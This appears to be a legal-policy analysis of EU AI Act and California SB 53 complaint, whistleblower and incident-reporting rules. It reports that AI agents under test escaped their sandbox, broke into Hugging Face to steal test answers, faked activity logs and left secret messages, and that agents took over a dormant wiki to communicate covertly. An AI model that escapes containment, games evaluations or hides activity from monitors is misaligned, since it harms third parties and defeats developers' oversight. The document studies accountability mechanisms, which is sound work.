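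The rules that apply to products also limit what a member of the public can complain about. The Act's prohibitions and many of its transparency duties are in force, but lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in regulated products. A chatbot that helps a user break into a network doesn't obviously breach any rule now in force for AI systems.

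The Act's prohibitions and the Code of Practice overlap mainly on harmful manipulation. The Act bans certain systems that manipulate people, and the Code makes signatories treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Someone who showed that a developer's chatbot manipulates users in a prohibited way could file a complaint, and the AI Office could then ask what the developer had claimed about the model. Such a complaint might also give the Commission greater access to the company. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that amendments made in July 2026 gave the Commission inspection powers over AI systems under its exclusive supervision. Its powers over models don't include searching a company's offices.

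The Commission is still writing the procedure for these cases. Its October draft covers access to the file. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked for stronger protection for third parties who supply information.

An outsider with evidence about a model can always send the AI Office an ordinary letter or email. The office can investigate on its own initiative, so the message doesn't need to qualify as a complaint. The EU treaties entitle EU citizens to an answer when they write to the Commission, but the answer may be only an acknowledgement.

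### Reports from insiders

The whistleblower tool is the only one of the three that accepts anonymous reports about models. It is open to insiders, a broad group that includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A security researcher who once tested models for the developer under contract could probably use the tool to report what that work revealed, but a researcher who had only used the public product could not.

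The sender uploads a report and any documents, then communicates with the AI Office through a secure inbox. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, officials can ask follow-up questions there without learning who the sender is. This makes the tool more useful than an anonymous letter, because officials who are told that a developer skipped a test will usually need to ask which test it was, which version of the model was involved, and who made the decision.

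Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the matter. The sender should get feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These steps do not oblige the office to open an investigation.

*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), states that three dedicated staff receive all reports and that the office needs the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI supports insiders at AI companies and advised on the channel's policies, so it is not an independent observer. It called the framework promising but said it could not verify how well the protections work in practice.

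A secure inbox can't always keep a whistleblower anonymous. If only four people attended the meeting where a developer dropped a safeguard, the developer may guess who reported it from the AI Office's first question. The whistleblower then needs legal protection against retaliation.

### The Whistleblower Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act supplies that protection by applying Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, to reports of infringements, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* explains. The protection took effect on 2 August 2026. During the whistleblower tool's first eight months, people who reported a breach of the AI Act had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless the breach also fell within a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. AIWI argued that the Directive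 applied from the start because the whole Act counts as product safety law, but the Commission did not treat protection as automatic.

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work. Koivula and Koch, in a guide written before August 2026, list employees, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, subcontractors, suppliers and former staff. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and people who help with the report.

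A whistleblower needs only to have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach the Directive covers, and doesn't have to prove the breach. An employer that then dismisses, demotes or harasses the whistleblower has to show that this had nothing to do with the report. Remedies can include reinstatement and back pay. Trade secrets are a particular worry for anyone holding a confidential Model Report. Koivula and Koch say that a whistleblower may disclose them only if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest.

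There are three ways to disclose a breach:

1. **Internally.** Organisations with 50 or more workers must have a reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
2. **Externally, to an authority.** A whistleblower can do this after an internal report, at the same time, or without making one at all.
3. **Publicly, for example through the press.** The Directive protects this only under certain conditions. Either the whistleblower has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or there is imminent danger to the public interest, or an external report would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work because, for instance, the authority is colluding with the company.

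An employee might meet the imminent danger condition if they believe a released model can help people build weapons, but probably not if they think the safety margin in a Model Report is too small. In the second case, they should go to the AI Office first.

Article 6 of the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. It also protects people who report anonymously and are later identified. A report through the AI Office's tool should therefore qualify for protection. Koivula and Koch had expected reports to national authorities to carry the strongest protection, because it wasn't yet clear how the channels for AI Act breaches would work together.

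National law is a bigger source of doubt. A directive binds member states, and employees normally rely on the national laws that implement it. Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to those laws. They also cite a 2024 Commission report that found weaknesses in how several countries had implemented the Directive, including its measures against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the Directive covers reports about risks from models that a developer uses only in-house, because it is unclear how far the AI Act covers such use.

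### Staff outside the EU

Anyone in the world can use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive protects only some of them. AIWI says that an employee in California could use the tool but would get no EU protection against retaliation. It says protection depends on whether EU law governs the person's contract. Koivula and Koch describe a wider rule that also covers someone who works in the EU on a non-EU contract. Under both accounts, someone who works outside the EU on an EU contract would be protected, and citizenship is not a condition for protection.

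This gap is serious because several of the leading developers are American and many of the people who design their tests and safeguards work in the United States. AIWI notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower programme might protect some of these workers if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. California's protections for AI employees cover reports to the state's Attorney General and federal authorities but don't mention foreign regulators.

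The Code of Practice reaches some of these workers indirectly. Under Measure 8.3, signatories should promote a healthy risk culture. The listed signs of one include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give competent authorities information about systemic risks, if they reasonably believe it to be true. The measure isn't limited to staff in the EU, so the AI Office could treat retaliation in San Francisco as evidence that a signatory was not following the Code.

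Measure 8.3 is part of a voluntary code between companies and the AI Office. It gives workers no right to compensation, and it wouldn't get anyone their job back. For now, anonymity is the best protection for an American employee who reports to the AI Office.

### If the AI Office does nothing

A sender who gets no reply can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, including unreasonable delay and failure to reply. EU citizens, residents, and organisations registered in the EU can complain for free. They must first raise the problem with the Commission, and must complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning the facts. The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to act and would be unlikely to decide whether a model is dangerous, but could press the Commission to answer a complaint or explain why it closed one.

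The EU courts have more power, but they are much harder to use. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows an action for failure to act. The complainant must first formally call on the Commission to act. The Commission then has two months to define its position, and if it does not, the complainant has another two months to sue. A company that made its demand on 1 December 2026 could sue from early February 2027 until about the start of April. If the Commission replied in January that it would not investigate, the action would normally fail, because a refusal counts as defining a position.

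The complainant would then have to seek annulment of the refusal under Article 263, and would need standing to do so. A person can normally challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it concerns them directly and individually. Since the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, the Court of Justice has required applicants to show that a decision affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. A dangerous model threatens many people in much the same way, so hardly any of them can meet this test. A similar condition applies to actions for failure to act. Even an applicant with standing would have to show that the Commission was obliged to act, but the Act mostly uses the word "may".

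A downstream provider has the best chance of challenging the Commission in court over a complaint, because the Act gives it a personal right to complain. It could point to EU competition law, where certain complainants can obtain a formal rejection and challenge it in court, but judges still let the Commission set priorities and decline cases if it examines the complaint carefully and gives reasons. The AI Act doesn't provide for a formal rejection, and no EU court appears to have decided whether one is required. If the Commission opened proceedings and then closed them, the provider would at least have a decision to challenge.

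Complaints to national authorities fall under national law, so the remedies vary by country. EU data protection law lets people go to court if an authority gives them no update on their complaint for three months, but the AI Act has no equivalent right.

### Use of the tools so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published how many complaints or reports the three tools have received. No complaint by a downstream provider against a model developer is publicly known, nor is any whistleblower report through the AI Office's tool. The AI Office handles both confidentially, so it may have received some that are not publicly known, and one could have prompted a question in its August or autumn requests for information. Articles 85, 87 and 89 don't require it to publish even anonymised totals.

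## Incident reports and the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

Both laws require developers, at least formally, to tell an authority about certain serious events involving their models, whereas complaints, alerts and whistleblower reports depend on somebody choosing to come forward. An incident report can be strong evidence against a safety claim because it comes from the company that made the claim.

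A developer might claim in its published framework that its models cannot reach outside systems during testing. If a model then escapes and damages another company's servers, an official can compare the developer's incident report with the framework and ask whether the containment was ever as strong as claimed and whether there were earlier warnings. If the developer had claimed only that escapes were unlikely, one escape would not disprove the claim, but the developer would have to explain how it made that estimate.

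Incident reporting works only if the developer notices the event and the event meets the legal definition. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

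1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the modification or theft of them, that "results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm that occurs when a "catastrophic risk" materialises;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes "death or bodily injury";
4. a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

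Only the deception category can apply when nobody has suffered harm. The catastrophic category depends on the statute's threshold of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The clause itself sets no amount, so a lawyer could argue that smaller harm is enough if the underlying risk was that large. That reading would be odd where nobody died, because it would mean that a risk of mass death had materialised.

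The definition leaves out some deaths. Suppose a criminal obtains the researcher's prompt for bypassing a model's cyber filter and uses the model to attack a hospital's network, and a patient dies. Nobody stole the weights, and the model followed its user's instructions and did not deceive its developer. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and the statute's list also doesn't include cyberattacks directed by humans. The developer would not have to report the death, even though it is evidence against the claim that the filter keeps cyber risk acceptable.

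SB 53's employee protections use a slightly wider definition, under which the theft of a model's weights also counts if it damages property. That definition doesn't affect what developers must report.

### What a report contains and who sees it

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services.

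The report has to contain only four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, say how long it took to notice the incident, or describe what it will change. An official might not learn from the report whether a safeguard had failed or staff had never switched it on. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but the statute doesn't require one.

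A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to one million dollars. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

Members of the public can also report incidents. The office's cybersecurity centre has opened a secure portal for the public and developers, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a hearing that August. A public report must contain the same four items, and the reasons the incident qualifies will usually be the hardest to supply. Someone injured by an AI agent can prove the injury, but perhaps only the developer knows whether it had lost control of the model. The office doesn't have to review or reply to the report.

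California's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports, so a watchdog group can't request them and compare them with a developer's published framework. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security.

The office's anonymised annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, will go to the legislature and the Governor. If the first summary contains no incidents, that could mean that nothing serious happened or that serious events did not fit the definition.

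An incident could also contradict one of the confidential quarterly summaries in which large frontier developers report risks from internal use. If a developer reported in June that its test environments were secure and a model escaped in July, officials would have good reason to question the June assessment.

The statute requires a summary of "any" assessment but sets no minimum standard for assessments. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI analysis (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), warns that rules of this kind can encourage a company to assess less, or less rigorously. In California, a large developer that skipped an assessment might break its own framework, which must describe how it handles risks from internal use, but enforcement would depend on someone discovering the omission.

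### The July 2026 incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. The company had been testing the hacking skills of two models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. As far as is publicly known, nobody had instructed them to do this.

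The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI later told California lawmakers that it had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face's customer data.

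OpenAI's disclosure led to others. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic, an outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models hadn't broken out of it. The models' instructions said that the environment was not connected. Meta disclosed a similar incident.

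The OpenAI case is strong evidence against any claim that a developer can reliably contain its models during testing. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards on public products, because OpenAI had switched some of them off. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the lawmakers that the test conditions did not represent normal deployment. That is a reasonable defence of ChatGPT, but SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from using models internally, and the test conditions are the relevant ones for assessing those risks.

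### Whether California law required a report

The statute's categories for model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. No public account mentions a death or injury, so neither category applies, even though OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents in the everyday sense.

The incident also fell far short of the catastrophic category. The statute lists autonomous cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control as catastrophic events, so the incident was of a listed kind. But the threshold for financial harm is a billion dollars, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

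That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena break down into three elements. All three must be present.

The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as using deceptive techniques against the developer. But they might just have been using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the investigation knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

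In late August, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, provided better evidence after investigating the incident under limits agreed with OpenAI. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. Faking a log looks like deception under almost any definition, though it would still matter whether the agents were trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring.

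The law does not cover behaviour that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed it to make agents deceive the company or attack a real business.

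Arnold and Llerena think materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. An agent that can hack on its own could do more damage than one that can't, but most improvements in AI capability increase the potential for damage. The actual harm was also far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

A reasonable counterargument is that the statute requires the behaviour to *demonstrate* increased risk, so the harm done on this occasion shouldn't settle the matter. Agents that escape and attack a stranger's servers without instructions have shown two of the behaviours that the law treats as possible routes to catastrophe. But the statute doesn't specify a baseline for that increase. If OpenAI's own risk assessments rated the danger higher after the incident than before, that would be good evidence that this requirement was met.

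Arnold and Llerena concluded that the answer was unclear and arguably no. The faked logs make the case for mandatory reporting stronger than it was in July, and most of the remaining doubt is about catastrophic risk. The developer judges these questions first, and an official would need the facts in a report to check its answer. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes the duty to report depend on information that reporting is meant to produce.

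### The hearing of 10 August

Two California State Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made their disclosures voluntarily. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53.

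Snow didn't say which threshold, but it could have been the computing threshold that decides whether SB 53 covers a developer, or the definition of a critical safety incident. The definition is more likely, because Snow also said that the office had briefed frontier developers on their SB 53 reporting duties since the incidents, which would make little sense if it thought the law didn't apply to them. A spokesperson later defended the narrow definition to Mission Local, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable.

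That is a reasonable argument for leaving out ordinary security failures. If a criminal steals customer records from an AI company, the state learns little about the risks of the company's models. At OpenAI, however, the models carried out the attack. Snow drew the same distinction at the hearing, telling lawmakers that no human attacker had directed any of the intrusions.

The office does not appear to have explained how it applied the deception category. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing left that category out, describing the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than a billion dollars in damage. There is also no public sign that the office reconsidered after the evidence about faked logs came out.

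Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan doubted that the law was working at all, saying that no company had met its thresholds when it passed and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". This doubt seems too broad where published documents are concerned, since OpenAI has published a framework under SB 53. Compliance with the confidential duties is harder to establish. Snow said that the office can receive quarterly summaries but did not say whether any had arrived.

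Bauer-Kahan also argued the law left "gaping holes" because a cyberattack could be very serious without causing a billion dollars in damage. Snow said the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than anything it would receive under SB 53.

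That is probably right, given how little a mandatory report has to contain. Arnold and Llerena list questions that remained open after OpenAI's first account, including how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A report with only the four required items could leave all of these questions unanswered.

### How the definition became narrower

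The Legislature added the harm requirement late in the bill's passage. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the version amended on 5 September 2025, lists a recent change that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The analysis doesn't name the categories, but in the final text, theft of weights and loss of control count as incidents only if they cause death or injury. Without that condition, OpenAI might well have had to report the July incident as a loss of control.

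Other changes in the same list also reduced what the state and the public would learn. Lawmakers moved assessments of internal-use risk from public documents to confidential summaries, dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Industry groups still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. They also called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state.

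The worry about theft is reasonable, because a summary could describe weaknesses in an unreleased model. The objection to the 15-day deadline is weaker, since a developer can send a few sentences by then and amend them later.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. In July, he had told KQED that SB 53 was still strong but that the work wasn't finished.

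### The same event under EU rules

The EU had a reporting duty before California did. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also report possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. California doesn't require reports of corrective measures.

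The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, that leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). One death is enough, and the definition doesn't exclude attacks that a human directs. The hospital attack would probably count in the EU if the model's part in it led to the patient's death.

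The Code of Practice sets deadlines for a signatory's first report, counted from when it learns that its model was involved.

| Kind of incident | Deadline | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No sign of this |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of a model's weights | 5 days | The best fit |
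| Death | 10 days | No sign of this |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Possible, depending on the damage and whether the agents reached personal data |

The Code also calls for much more detail than California does, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the developer's response and an analysis of the causes. Such a report could show which part of a safety claim failed.

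*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. The duty to report already applied in July, though the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking it.

In a future case, the duty to report could depend on whether the model involved had been released. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that Article 55's duties apply once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already available to the public. If an unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it owed no report.

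Two other incidents show how uncertain the EU's definition of a serious incident is. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, making roughly 18,000 posts over about two months. OpenAI confirmed this in September and filed an incident report with the Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report. Nothing was missing from the wiki, and nobody has shown measurable harm. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the takeover doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition.

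OpenAI did not formally report the other incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. A company that reports one doubtful case and not another may be applying a consistent rule, but outsiders can't tell what it is.

The Code has two features, both absent from SB 53, that should encourage reporting. Signatories agree in its recitals that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company less reason to interpret the definition narrowly. They must also take account of "near misses", a term that Hennis notes does not appear in the Act. A near miss can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report or reassess its framework, even if the signatory never files an incident report.

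Neither law helps much if the developer doesn't notice an incident. Outside researchers found the wiki, and Hugging Face found the intrusion into its own systems. Regular searches for unexpected behaviour would make mandatory reporting more useful, but SB 53 doesn't require them. The Code suggests checking public forums and software repositories after a model's release, but only as an option.

### Proposals to widen reporting

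On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company had fought SB 1047 and had supported SB 53 only after the Governor signed it.

OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development and monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face incident would almost certainly meet this description. The wiki takeover probably would not, unless the agents had exposed something confidential. An agent that escaped its test environment but never accessed anyone else's systems might not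 either, depending on whether it could have done so.

Arnold and Llerena propose a broader rule that would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. More generally, it would cover events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures. They would also give the state powers to refine the rules and to investigate to obtain details a first report left out.

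This approach is better for anyone who wants to test safety claims. An escape that harms nobody can contradict a claim about containment as clearly as a harmful one. If a report is due only after mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage, the government will usually have heard about the event already.

The main argument against a broader rule is that it could produce too many reports. Developers test models constantly, and small failures are common. The Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident report a developer submits, and minor reports could take time away from urgent ones. Before SB 53 passed, legislative analysts estimated that the office's work under the bill might cost the state in the low millions of dollars a year, even with its narrower definition. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices that California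 still has to make.

Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the extra reports short and less urgent. A developer could file a brief notice and follow it with a fuller account after dealing with the incident, or report less serious events at regular intervals. Companies might also be allowed to combine and anonymise some reports, so that those that search hardest for problems aren't penalised for finding them. Combined, anonymous reports would be less useful for challenging a particular developer's claim, so the state's files, at least, should name the company in any incident that contradicts a published claim.

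OpenAI's proposal would cost developers more, because it requires monitoring and stronger security as well as reports. The company said its own improvements had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such rules could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, but accepted that they might both favour OpenAI and be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had warned the Governor that early-stage teams often couldn't absorb compliance costs.

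Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring only large frontier developers, which already have most of SB 53's duties, to do the monitoring. A small company could still file a short report when one of its models broke into someone else's systems. Restricting the rule to frontier models would leave another gap, since Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models in its own incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but does not require it.

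OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so a change in California alone would leave the definition in force in those states. The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions may not help either, because the statute limits the review to which models and developers the law covers, not what counts as a critical safety incident.

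## Whistleblower protection for AI employees in California

A developer makes the first decision about whether SB 53 requires it to report an incident. Outsiders seldom have the facts to question that decision, but some of its employees do. An engineer may know that staff skipped a test described in the published framework, or that a risk summary left out the worst result. SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the California Labor Code, which forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who take such information to the authorities.

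The chapter works alongside section 1102.5 of the same code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in any industry who report a breach of the law. Together they protect any employee of a frontier developer who reports a breach of SB 53, and a smaller group of safety staff who report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law. Neither protects an employee who goes to the press or to an independent evaluator. This gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom said the company had objected to their contact with outside safety organisations.

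### Who is a covered employee

Section 1107, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition depends on the employee's duties, regardless of job title, and applies even if no incident has occurred.

It's unclear how many employees the law covers. LawAI notes that theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so anyone with some responsibility for information security could claim to be covered. A narrower reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI expects the law to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide. Until one does, employees have to choose whether to report without a ruling on who is covered.

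A product engineer who happens to see a colleague alter a test result is probably not a covered employee. The engineer could still report a suspected breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5.

The employer must also be a frontier developer. Employees may find this easier to establish than outsiders would, since they can sometimes see how much computation a training run used. Once a company qualifies, the chapter applies to all its foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose models), including those below SB 53's computing threshold. A covered employee could therefore report a danger from a smaller model even though the company would not have to report an incident involving it.

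### What the employee must believe

Section 1107.1 protects a disclosure if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things:

1. a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety;
2. the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and truthful statements.

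The employee doesn't have to prove either and can turn out to be wrong.

The first ground matters most when a developer has followed all its own rules. A biologist on the safety team might find that a new model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen, while managers plan to release it with weak safeguards. If the published framework allows that decision, the release may not violate SB 53, but the biologist could still report the danger.

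The first ground has a high threshold. The risk must reach SB 53's catastrophic level of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, though the law sets no minimum probability, and the danger must also be to public health or safety. An employee who feared that a model would steal two billion dollars from banks without hurting anyone might therefore meet the definition of catastrophic risk but not qualify under this ground.

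For many safety claims, the second ground, which covers violations of SB 53, is more useful. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test its cyber filter before every release, then skip the test and publish a statement that it ran it. If the filter mainly protects against human criminals, the danger ground probably doesn't apply, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that people direct. But if the company is a large frontier developer, breaking its framework and making a materially false statement about following it are both violations, so an employee could report them without estimating the possible number of victims.

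### Who may receive the information

Outside the company, section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who takes the information to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Inside it, the section protects disclosures to the employee's superiors and to any other covered employee with the power to investigate, uncover or fix the problem. The employee can report outside the company without first raising the matter internally.

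Employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to LawAI, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation.

SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority". LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, both doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This second ambiguity should matter little, because the rest of SB 53 uses the title for the state official who enforces the law, and the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway.

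The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, even though it receives developers' incident reports. An employee can still report a legal violation there under section 1102.5, because the office is a government agency. But a covered employee who told the office about a danger that broke no law would not have the same protection as one who told the Attorney General.

A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent a protected disclosure. A non-disclosure agreement therefore can't stop a covered employee from taking a qualifying concern to the Attorney General, though it can still stop the employee from giving the same information to a newspaper.

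The law does less to keep the employee's identity secret. California's public records law doesn't apply to covered employees' reports, and when the Attorney General publishes statistics, they must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. But the Attorney General may pass individual reports to lawmakers and other agencies, as with incident reports. Before doing so, the Attorney General must consider risks such as those to trade secrets and security, but isn't required to consider the risk of exposing the employee.

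SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to investigate or reply to a report. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. The biologist in the earlier example could therefore make a protected report about a dangerous release and find that no official had obvious power to stop it.

### The anonymous channel inside large developers

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report either kind of concern anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

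To send monthly updates to an anonymous person, a company needs a two-way system, such as a secure inbox. SB 53 doesn't specify what system to use or who should run the process. LawAI warns that a company could give the job to its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or to an executive whom employees might want to report. The law doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the sender, which may not be difficult if only a small safety team can use the channel.

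An employee needs only "good faith" to submit a report through the internal channel, but a retaliation claim under section 1107.1 requires reasonable cause for the employee's belief. LawAI points out that an employee who sincerely reports a weakly supported suspicion has used the channel properly, but may have no claim under that section if the company identifies and fires them.

Reports to directors are probably the channel's most valuable feature. They prevent a manager from quietly closing a complaint, and they leave a dated record of what the board knew. A developer that repeats a safety claim after its directors have read strong evidence against it would have trouble arguing that it did so in good faith.

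All frontier developers, large or small, must tell covered employees about their rights. They can post a notice at every workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure the employee acknowledges it.

### What SB 53 adds to the general law

| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
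| What they can report | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A violation of SB 53, or a danger from catastrophic risk |
| Outside recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency; a public body holding an inquiry | The Attorney General; a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A superior, or a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
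| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required of large frontier developers |

SB 53's broadest effect on whistleblowers comes from its rules on safety frameworks rather than its whistleblower provisions. Before 2026, an employee who knew that a company had broken its voluntary safety policy often had no legal violation to report, unless the company had also broken, say, a securities law. SB 53 made it unlawful for large developers to break their published frameworks or misrepresent how they follow them. Any employee can now report such violations under section 1102.5. According to LawAI, employees previously had no protection for correcting a company's statements about its safety framework.

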